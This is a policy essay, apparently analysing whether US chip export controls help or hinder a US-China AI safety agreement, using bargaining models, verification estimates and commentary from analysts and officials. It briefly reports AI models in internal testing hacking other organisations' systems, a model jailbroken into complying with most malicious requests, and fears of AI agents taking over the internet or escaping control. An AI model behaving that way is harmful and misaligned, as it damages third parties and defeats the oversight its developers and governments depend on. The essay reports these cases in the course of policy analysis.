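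The earlier example shows how denial could affect the follower's choice to sabotage the leader. Suppose that sabotage is worth 0.1 to the follower, after allowing for the chance of failure and retaliation. Before denial, the follower expects 0.20 from letting the leader win, so it does not attack. If denial increases the lead and leaves enmity at 0.5, the leader is more careful and the follower expects 0.30. The follower then has even less reason to attack. But if enmity also rises to 0.9, the follower expects only 0.03, and sabotage becomes the better choice. Denial could also make sabotage more attractive because a country with fewer data centres has less to lose if the other side retaliates against them.

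## The argument that denial makes agreement more likely

A country that expects to lose a race may attack the leader, but it may also offer to stop racing. Supporters of denial expect China to bargain. Their argument has five premises:

1. A state accepts limits on its AI only if it expects to do worse by racing on.
2. Denying China chips makes racing on worse for China.
3. China's leaders see this and do not expect to catch up.
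4. The United States still wants an agreement when it is well ahead.
5. China would keep the agreement because it would be afraid to break it.

### Who makes the argument

McGuire made the fullest case shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about dangerous AI, so it will not accept limits that stop it from catching up. He sees three ways for Washington to change that:

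- It could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that China keeps any agreement it signs.
- It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls to make the American lead as large as possible.
- It could leave its policy as it is and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and the test ban within a year of that crisis, after earlier nuclear talks had achieved nothing.

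McGuire recommends maximum pressure and a dialogue limited to safety. He argues that if Beijing saw the gap growing quickly and felt threatened by American AI, it would welcome even modest limits on that AI. His list of options leaves out loosening the controls in steps in return for commitments that Washington can check.

*2028* (2026), a policy memo from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came out the same month. It argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will rush out models without enough testing, and governments will put off regulation for fear of losing ground. Anthropic wants a US lead of 12–24 months by 2028, which it expects to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance.

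Bessent told CNBC (2026) that the United States could have full discussions with China about AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead. He may have meant that the lead made Beijing willing to talk, or that it made Washington comfortable doing so. McGuire's article supports the second reading, since it says the Chinese government has long wanted such a dialogue. If that is right, China's willingness to talk is not a concession won by the American lead.

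Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, made a similar claim in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He wrote that the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some. But the chip controls can explain at most part of any increase in leverage. They were already 19 months old at the time of the Geneva talks, and Washington has since both tightened and loosened them. AI itself has changed more. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

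### Three meanings of leverage

People who describe the chip controls as leverage may mean any of three policies, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Washington could offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. Domino Theory reported that Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, though he told The Wire China that he was not calling such a deal a "slam dunk". The offer is useful only if Beijing wants the chips, and it has kept most of the H200s it could have had out of the mainland.

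Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed asking for much more in return for chips. In a June 2026 essay, he suggested that democracies share chips freely with one another, deny them to everyone else, and admit other countries that meet their standards. One of those standards is rejecting AI-powered repression, so to join, China would have to change how it governs as well as how it builds AI.

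Alternatively, Washington could use the controls as leverage and lift them once China agrees to limits. Some supporters of a pause in AI development take this view, comparing the controls to weapons that a country gives up as part of an arms treaty, not before it. They argue that if China got equal compute first, it would have good prospects in a race and little reason to stop. Critics reply that a deal also requires trust, which is much scarcer between the two countries than leverage.

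In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose threatening to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both countries. A threat has an advantage over the existing controls, because China could avoid the harm by agreeing in time. Pressure can also work where an offer of American chips would not. Beijing may not want the chips, but it would certainly like an end to the restrictions on the tools and foundries that its own chip designers need. In either case, China has to believe that relief will come and last.

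The third policy, McGuire's, is to use the controls to widen the lead and never lift them. He would tell Beijing that the dialogue does not cover export controls, so nothing China promised about safety could get it more chips. Anthropic's memo does not offer to lift the controls either. Beall wants the United States to keep tightening them while the two governments cooperate on a narrow set of shared dangers.

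Under McGuire's plan, therefore, China could gain only restraint by American developers, because the plan doesn't trade chips for safety. Some objections don't apply to it, since it doesn't depend on Beijing wanting H200s or believing a promise to sell them. But China would have a reason to sign only if the United States were willing to limit itself.

Current American policy does not consistently follow any of the three. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the administration as selling access to the highest bidder, without a coherent strategy for competing with China.

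### What denial does to the terms

A simple calculation shows how denial affects the range of deals both countries would accept. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 units and losing is worth nothing. An unrestrained race has a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. An agreement would reduce that risk to 5%, leaving an expected 95 units for the two countries to divide however they liked.

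If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 42 units to it (70% of 60) and 28 to China. An agreement could give each country that much and still leave 25 units to share. If denial raises the American chance of winning to 90%, racing is worth 63 units to the United States and only 7 to China, but an agreement would still leave 25 units to share.

| American chance of winning | Risk of disaster in a race | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers an equal split (47.5 each) to racing? |
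|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42 | 28 | Both |
| 90% | 30% | 63 | 7 | Only China |
| 90% | 60% | 36 | 4 | Both |

Denying China chips would lead it to settle for less, as supporters of denial argue, but the United States would also demand more. Denial therefore changes the terms of a deal without widening the range of terms both countries would accept, which exists because the race is dangerous.

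In practice the countries could not divide the benefits so freely. The most natural limits on training are equal ones, and Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the second row, the United States would let China have at most 32 of the 95 units. If China insisted on half, denial would rule out a deal that had been possible before.

The premise that denial hurts China's prospects is fairly secure. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Companies that want chips have reason to exaggerate, but this executive was contradicting the official line that the controls are futile. Still, if denial also convinces Beijing that losing the race would be terrible, both racing and a deal that keeps China behind will look worse to it.

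### Whether China expects to catch up

McGuire accepts that China currently believes it can close the gap. His argument is about a future in which much tighter controls have more than doubled the American lead.

Even then, Beijing might expect to recover. In Rhodium's projections, fast growth in Chinese chip production would undo much of the effect of tight controls by 2030. A government that expects such growth would do better to wait and negotiate from a stronger position. In the example above, if China expects its chance of winning to return to 40%, it has no reason to settle now for a little more than 7 units.

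However, China may not have until 2030. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders came to share this view, they would find both waiting and any deal that kept them behind much less attractive.

Chinese behaviour does not clearly show whether the pressure is working. Beall met Communist Party advisers and directors of AI laboratories in China, and wrote in Townhall that they all complained about the controls and then asked to talk about managing risks instead of competing. Beall took this as a sign that American policy was succeeding. McGuire thinks Beijing wants safety talks mainly to get the controls loosened, which would explain the same behaviour just as well.

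When Beall mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually built up nuclear cooperation, a Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire similarly reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to that country's decline. Leaders who believe this may think signing an agreement from weakness is more dangerous than continuing to race from behind, so denying them chips might not lead them to sign one.

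### Why a country far ahead would limit itself

The most doubtful premise is that the United States would still want an agreement once it was far ahead. McGuire says China would have little leverage in the negotiations he hopes for. He does not explain why the United States would then accept the limits on American AI that are supposed to attract China.

Two proposals for verifying AI agreements suggest that a country that is behind might need a way to hurt the leader before the leader will limit itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that need an operating licence, so that each group of countries could switch off much of the other's AI compute. This would let the countries that are behind press the leaders to slow down or share technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines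 a future in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips but agrees to let China check that US AI development is slow, because China has threatened war. The size of the leader's lead does not help bring about agreement in either scenario.

A large lead could also make an agreement unnecessary, because the United States could use part of it to make its AI safe without China's consent. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that if export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead for this purpose.

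American leaders say that they need China to join a longer pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 Bessent said the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei supports a pause only if it is verifiable and global and includes China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). But both men spoke when most estimates put China less than a year behind. If China were two years behind, the United States could pause for much longer without China's agreement.

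Supporters of denial can reply that accidents and misuse threaten the leader too. In the last row of the table, where the risk of disaster is 60%, even a country with a 90% chance of winning prefers an equal split. The reply is sound, but a country with a large lead would prefer a split only at a higher risk than a country in a close race would. With a 60% chance of winning, the United States would prefer an equal split once the risk passed about 21%, but with a 90% chance, the risk would have to pass about 47%. And if a longer lead made the race safer, as supporters of denial also claim, the United States would have even less reason to make a deal.

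Some evidence suggests that Americans are becoming more frightened. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reports. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

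The government has also restricted American companies while China was close behind. It took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These actions count against Anthropic's claim that a close race deters regulation, but other evidence supports it. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of testing before release. Officials reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The lobbyists may have been worried about China, but they may also have been worried about other American companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American developers blame China for their haste, although the strongest pressure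 seems to come from each other. A longer lead over China would not relieve that pressure.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, but it likewise doesn't show that they would take more if they were further behind. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, according to its memo. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also competes with these developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting their access to chips.

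The danger of misuse gives the United States a reason to want some commitments no matter how far ahead it is. Bessent told CNBC that the purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A terrorist group that downloads a dangerous Chinese model threatens Americans even if American models are much better.

Loss of control is different because the leader's own laboratories, which build the most capable AI, are a likely source of an accident. Washington can regulate those laboratories without China's agreement, which it needs only if it wants to slow AI development for longer than its lead allows.

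The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably sees a rushed American model as a greater danger than anything Chinese laboratories might build. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster posted that any rules the United States proposed must apply equally to American companies. Many observers took this as a statement of Beijing's conditions. The two countries may therefore be able to make an exchange that doesn't involve chips, in which China restricts the release of dangerous models and the United States limits how its companies develop new ones. Denial adds little to that exchange, and it could reduce what Washington is willing to offer by making the United States more confident of winning.

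### Whether China would keep the deal

McGuire expects China to comply because it would fear that Washington, with its better AI, would detect cheating and retaliate. But he also says that any agreement limiting China's ability to catch up would be impossible to verify now. Both claims can be right only if a larger lead makes detection much easier, and McGuire does not explain how it would. Better AI could help American analysts search satellite images and intercepted messages, but they still could not easily find out what the computers in a closed data centre were doing.

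The risk of being caught may also deter cheating less over time. In Gan's model of a pause, both countries keep installing chips while their AI doesn't advance, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the country that is behind could catch up by cheating. It would need 12 months at first, but less than six after two years. Once it needs less than about seven months, the monitoring required to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last about 32 months instead of 19, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. This is a reason to keep limiting China's compute during a pause, but that is hard to do while giving China chips in exchange for agreeing.

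China would also need some assurance that the United States was keeping its side of the deal. McGuire discusses only China's compliance. A country two years behind could do little to punish a leader that secretly resumed development, so a larger lead makes the American promise harder to believe.

Export controls could help enforce an agreement after both countries had signed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that countries in a chip agreement keep their controls so that they can withhold advanced chips from states that refuse to regulate AI. They could also punish a member that cheated by withholding chips from it, but only if members normally received chips. Under McGuire's plan China would get none whether it complied or not, so Washington would have to threaten something else, such as resuming the race at full speed or sabotaging Chinese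 data centres.

Cutting off rented compute would be a more useful penalty, because the owner of a data centre can do it at once. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. China could then lose that access if it cheated. Washington's remote-access rule restricts large Chinese tenants but doesn't offer them easier access in return for a safety commitment.

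## The argument that denial makes agreement less likely

In its memo, Anthropic expects a large American lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that the memo never explains how that engagement would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial", Domino Theory reported. He thinks that publicly attributing China's progress to illicit copying, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical safety talks harder.

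Critics like Triolo expect the controls to hurt the chances of agreement in four ways. The Chinese government may take them as proof of hostility and become suspicious of every safety proposal. Talks about safety may turn into talks about chips. China may build its own chips, so that Washington has less to offer in negotiations and any inspectors have more hardware to track down. And officials and companies that gain from the rivalry may become more influential in both countries.

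The argument has a strong version, that no agreement is possible while the controls last, and a weak version, that the only possible agreements are ones that require little of either side, such as hotlines and declarations. Mallaby's view is close to the weak version. He told The Wire China that he had supported the controls in a January 2023 essay but changed his mind after eight days in China in 2026. In about 30 conversations there, people kept raising AI safety before he did, although former Biden officials had told him that the Chinese did not care about it. His translator warned him that he was hearing an elite conversation and that the Communist Party mostly wanted to accelerate.

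Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" because they cover chips, chipmaking tools and even advice from people with American connections. He still would not give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with them in place. He would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" if that secured a pact requiring both governments to review models before release and stop developers from publishing the most dangerous ones.

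### Safety proposals that look like containment

Beijing cannot observe American motives, so it has to infer them from American policy. Suppose it starts out thinking that Washington's main aim is equally likely to be holding China down or making AI safe. A government that wanted to hold China down would restrict chips, say, 90% of the time, and one that wanted to make AI safe would do so, say, 60% of the time. Seeing the restrictions, Beijing should raise its estimate of a hostile motive from 50% to 60%. If Washington had sold the chips, the estimate would have fallen to 20%.

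Washington then proposes a limit on training. There is a 60% chance that a hostile government would propose a limit that binds only China, compared with 30% for a government worried about safety. The chance of proposing one that binds American companies equally is 10% for the hostile government and 40% for the one worried about safety.

| Probability of a hostile motive, as Beijing sees it | Before any proposal | After a proposal that binds both countries | After a proposal that binds only China |
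|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls in place | 60% | 27% | 75% |
| Chips on sale | 20% | 6% | 33% |

In this example, the controls make any proposal look worse, as the critics claim, but an equal limit proposed under them arouses less suspicion than a one-sided limit proposed without them. The numbers are invented, though Beijing has asked for something like an equal limit. On 30 August 2026, a state broadcaster account that often signals official thinking posted that any substantive talks would require proof of equal rules for American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post also called for the two sides to decide together what counted as a real security threat and what was only competition. Washington could meet both conditions without lifting any controls.

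The clearest case of a safety proposal being taken for containment came two weeks later. Amodei's September essay in favour of a slowdown also called for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of containment provisions, and that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) finds the same tension in the July letter from AI company employees, since pacing AI worldwide would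 need help from China, which Anthropic wants to hold back.

Chinese readers do not always react this way. In January 2026 Amodei had published another long essay on the dangers of AI, which strongly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised it faithfully the next day and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). AI Era writes for people interested in technology, whereas Global Times was commenting on policy proposals less than two weeks before a summit. Chinese researchers can apparently separate a safety argument from its author's views on chips, but the officials who would sign an agreement either can't or have reasons not to.

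Zilan Qian's essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* objects to the label, arguing that Americans who conflate the two hurt the cause of AI safety in China. She describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese colleagues and assumed they would approve. She writes that "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

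A reply published by Silicon Ranch argues that the controls do make the world safer, because fewer people end up with powerful AI. It says it is a mistake to overlook that the controls also affect who those people are. It ranks controls with dialogue first, controls alone second and dialogue alone last. It argues that controls and dialogue can work together because different organisations handle them. The US government restricts chips, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, talk about safety.

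That division of labour may well protect conversations between researchers, but it can't protect an agreement between governments, because the American government that would sign the agreement also runs the controls. The reply concedes that stopping China from building leading models hampers engagement unnecessarily, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

China's main statement on AI safety, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control and for testing according to risk. It also opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. China released it one day after the United States announced its second round of chip rules, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since Xi presented it at a long-planned forum. Two weeks later, China signed a declaration on the dangers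 of advanced AI at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, so resentment of the controls evidently did not stop it from endorsing safety in general terms.

Suspicion can also give way to fear. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lee wrote that Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such hacking tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. According to Lee, this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. The change took about a month, and the chip controls were in force throughout.

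### When the subject changes to chips

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who hoped to get the export controls lifted. Carnegie opposes easing the controls in return for safety commitments, so it has no reason to exaggerate how much the controls hindered the talks.

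Three research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai openly link chips to the AI dialogue. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they describe chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". This makes some sense, because a shipment of chips is easier to measure than goodwill. The research assistants also think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. In their view, paying the US government a share of the price and sending the chips through America for testing would mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

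However, chips do not have to dominate the agenda. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said that they had not come up, then said that they had. Either way, the two governments agreed to resume the AI dialogue. The Fudan paper attributes the agreement to Bessent's focus on terrorists and criminals, which shifted the conversation from rivalry to a threat that both countries could admit they shared.

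Lifting chip controls would not secure AI safety talks, because Beijing links safety talks to other disputes too. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it had suspended them because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The nuclear talks would probably still have stopped if Washington had lifted every chip control that summer.

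The suspension shows that the chip controls are not Beijing's only grievance, so removing them might achieve little. But it also shows that Beijing will give up talks about a shared danger to punish an act it considers hostile, which is what critics of the controls fear. So far China has done this over Taiwan, not over chips. The Geneva meeting took place seven months after the second round of chip rules, and China announced no comparable suspension after the third.

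The break was also incomplete. Four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Xi agreed with President Biden in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had stopped the regular meetings, where American officials would have asked about its growing arsenal, but was still willing to make a declaration that required no inspection.

### Chips that outsiders cannot count

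The controls also push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns that the controls may speed up China's development of advanced chips and rearrange supply chains so that later controls have less effect. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that how much this matters depends on timing. Ding expects AI to take a decade or more to change the balance of power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and by then China could have a large chip industry. Amodei warned in September that groups of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months. If he is right that AI is moving this fast, China's chip industry will still be small when compute matters most, and Ding's objection is much weaker.

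Chinese-made chips would also make an agreement harder to verify. Suppose China has compute equal to 2 million H100s, 60% of it on American-designed chips that outsiders can trace through sales records. If they can estimate the Chinese-made remainder only to within 25%, up to 200,000 H100-equivalents could be unaccounted for. If the total grows to 4 million and the American-designed share falls to 20%, that figure rises to 800,000, about ten times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. An error of 25% is optimistic, since Epoch AI's range for Horinger alone ran from less than half its central estimate to almost double.

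Ding thinks tighter controls would be especially harmful if on-chip verification becomes useful. Chips with this feature can report where they are or what kind of work they are doing. China would have to trust a foreign chip that sends information to outsiders, and the controls have made that trust harder to build. The Fudan authors write that the American requirement to test H200s has already increased Chinese worries about tampering and backdoors.

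Chips can be hard to trace for reasons other than denial, and Chinese chips could still be counted. Few Chinese factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors who could visit them might track production fairly well. But they would need Beijing's permission, whereas Washington can follow legal sales of American chips through the seller. Smuggled chips are harder to trace than either, and there would be much less smuggling if the sales were legal.

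China's drive for its own chips began before the 2022 controls. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund in 2019 had 204 billion, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so spending accelerated only a little after the controls. The funds are only part of the state's support, though, and American restrictions also began before 2022. Washington got the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines in 2019, as Asia Times notes, and cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so only the first fund predates both measures.

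Supporters of denial add that the controls on chipmaking tools have slowed China down. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, interviewer Jordan Schneider said that without the controls SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. Chhabra, who helped run technology policy in the Biden White House and then joined Anthropic, agreed. He was defending his own work, but the claim is plausible because so few companies make chipmaking tools.

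The two kinds of control therefore have opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on chips gives it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while a ban on tools limits how many chips it can supply to them. Selling chips and withholding tools would weaken China's chip industry most, but only if Beijing let its companies buy the chips, which it now mostly does not. The Fudan paper expresses doubt that China will build critical computing systems on a foreign supply it considers unstable. If the controls led Beijing to that view, lifting them will not quickly change it. This makes the self-sufficiency argument stronger as a criticism of the 2022 decision than as a reason to lift the controls today.

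### People who gain from the rivalry

Triolo wrote for DigiChina that the calmer relations of 2026 would remain fragile unless both presidents restrained the hardliners at home. He thinks "escalate to de-escalate" won't work, because each control invites retaliation that hurts more companies and allies.

Lee describes a dispute in China between security hawks, who want American chips to be only a short-term bridge, and "development boosters", who want the compute. Each time Washington cuts off a supply, it strengthens the hawks' case that China should never have depended on that supply. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, similarly argues that tighter controls deepen the dependence on resources that ties Chinese AI developers to the state's priorities, and so strengthen the system that Washington wants to weaken.

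However, Chinese officials who take a hard line on chips don't necessarily take one on safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, ABC News reported. An official who distrusts American chips may be just as worried about what American AI could do to Chinese networks.

American technology companies cite the race with China to argue for export controls and military partnerships and against safety rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Talk of a race helps both people who want the controls and people who simply want fewer rules, so it would probably continue if the controls ended.

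Denial also shrinks the group of American companies that lose money when relations get worse. Intel, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell all used to earn more in China than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. The Fudan authors say China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20% to around 5%. A company with few Chinese sales has less reason to lobby for better relations, although Nvidia has kept lobbying hard.

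Some of the damage falls directly on people who work on safety. Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted international safety meetings, on the Entity List. The international network of government AI safety institutes also left out Chinese institutions, as an article in The Wire China notes. Neither step denies China much compute, and Washington could reverse both without selling China any chips.

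Even so, Chinese work on AI safety has grown under the controls. Monthly Chinese output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in Jewish World Review. China also set up CnAISDA, its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks CnAISDA has given more prominence to experts who seem sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks, and that it may be influencing Xi. The obstacles Carnegie lists to CnAISDA's work with Americans include hawkish attitudes in both countries, the uncertain future of the American institute, and the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity. The last two have little to do with chips.

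Contacts between experts have continued too. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes recent discussions with Americans on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, where many people shared similar worries whatever their politics. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China in late April to make the American case about loss of control. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, criticises technology barriers raised in the name of national security, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. In April 2025, Xiao called for the two countries to build trust and address "the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). None of these people can commit the Chinese government to anything, but they would have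 to work out the details of an inspection scheme.

### No agreement, or only cheap ones

The strong version of the argument is false, because the two governments agreed on the hotline and the human-control principle while the chip controls were in force.

The earlier formula can explain why, once it includes what China gains from the agreement itself. Call that gain *b*. China should sign if

*b* + (1 − *a*)*p* > *c* + *f*,

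where, as before, the ban costs China *p* and stays despite compliance with probability *a*, and the commitment costs it *c* now and *f* later. If Beijing is certain that the ban will stay (*a* = 1), the second term disappears, and China should sign anything that is worth more to it than it costs. A hotline that brings a gain of 3 and costs 1 passes easily. Now take a limit on training with *c* = 30 and *f* = 50, and suppose that *b* = 20 and *p* = 100. China should accept this limit only if *a* is below 0.4. If the controls have convinced Beijing that Washington wants to hold it down for good, *a* is much higher than that, and only cheap agreements remain.

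Some Chinese commentators expected this outcome. Asia Times reported that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", because Washington would not compromise on technology access or export controls. The agreements since then fit his prediction fairly well. But they also fit McGuire's view that Beijing does not yet feel enough pressure to offer more, and rivals seldom make demanding agreements anyway. The INF Treaty is evidence against the weak version as a general rule, though it did not limit the use of the embargoed technology.

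The weak version also depends on *b* staying small. In the example, if a serious accident raised the value of a training limit to China from 20 to more than 80, China should accept the limit even if it expected the chip ban to last forever. A smaller rise in *b* would be enough if the limit also bound American companies, because *f* would be lower.

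## Whether chips can be traded for safety at all

A Chinese government that gained little from a training limit would want something in return for accepting one, most obviously chips. But chips would make China stronger the next time the two governments negotiated. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

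### Paying a rival in power

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so every concession weakens the state that makes it.

Fearon found that states will concede land that adds to the other side's military power, as long as each concession is small, because losing a small piece of land is less harmful than fighting a war over it. They do concede less, though, because the land strengthens the other side in later rounds. In the simplest version of the model, if next year's benefits count for 0.9 as much as this year's, each concession is a tenth of what it would be if land had no effect on military power.

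Bargaining can fail when a small concession would suddenly make the side receiving it much more powerful. If the next strip of land contains the only mountain pass, the state that gains it could demand much more, and its promise not to would be hard to believe. The other state may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass.

The reasoning is similar for chips, although the alternative to a deal is to keep racing under the ban. Suppose a certain amount of compute would let a country build AI that does most of its AI research. The shipment that brought China up to that amount would be like the mountain pass. An American official who thinks such a threshold is close has good reason to refuse any sale. One who expects AI to change the balance of power over decades, as Ding does, can risk selling some chips to see what happens.

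In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in a state's chance of winning can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes this to the war's costs becoming negligible compared with everything the states expect to gain in future. If war instead destroys a fixed share *d* of what they are fighting over, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For a war that destroys a fifth of the value, that is 25 percentage points. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by agreeing.

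In the earlier example of a race with a 30% risk of disaster, racing was worth 70 units to the two countries together and an agreement was worth 95, a gain of 25. Without discounting, a shipment of chips would rule out a deal only if it raised China's chance of winning by more than about 36 percentage points. No single shipment of H200s is likely to do that. But if the risk of disaster were only 10%, racing would be worth 90 units, and a rise of six points would be enough to rule out a deal. Offering chips in exchange for an agreement therefore makes more sense the more dangerous both governments think the race is.

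Fearon also finds that if small gains in resources change the odds of winning a lot, a series of concessions gradually gives nearly everything to the side that starts clearly ahead. If they change the odds only a little, the concessions stop at a rough balance. In the first case, the United States would have no reason to hand over any chips. In the second, it could safely trade them in small amounts, but it would tend to give up its lead gradually.

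### What the giver loses

A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much what a country offers in exchange for safety. Suppose two countries compete for something worth 1 unit a year, and a shipment of chips moves 0.15 units from the giver to the receiver every year, starting next year. The giver counts next year's loss at 0.9 of its value, the following year's at 0.81, and so on.

If the shift is permanent, the giver loses 0.15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1.35. If the chips lose 35% of their relative value each year as better ones appear, it loses 0.15 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.65), or about 0.33. If the giver rents out the compute and cuts it off after a year, it loses 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

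The safety commitment must be worth more to the giver than it loses. Suppose that the commitment is worth 0.2 a year, also starting next year, for as long as the receiver keeps it:

| What the receiver gets | Loss to the giver | Years of compliance needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent shift | 1.35 | 14 |
| Chips that lose 35% of their value a year | 0.33 | 2 |
| One year of rented compute | 0.135 | 1 |

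Renting is no cheaper if the deal lasts, since renewing the rental every year forever would also cost the giver 1.35. But the giver can stop renting if the receiver stops keeping its side of the deal, so it never has to rely on the receiver's compliance for more than a year at a time.

By the same numbers, China will not make a commitment that sets it back by 1 in return for compute worth 0.135 to it. Temporary access to compute therefore goes best with a commitment that China could also withdraw, such as a year of joint testing in return for a year of compute.

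Chips lose value quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, argues that leading chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. But a shipment that is obsolete by 2029 could still shift power permanently if the next two years decide who leads in AI.

### Making the payment reversible

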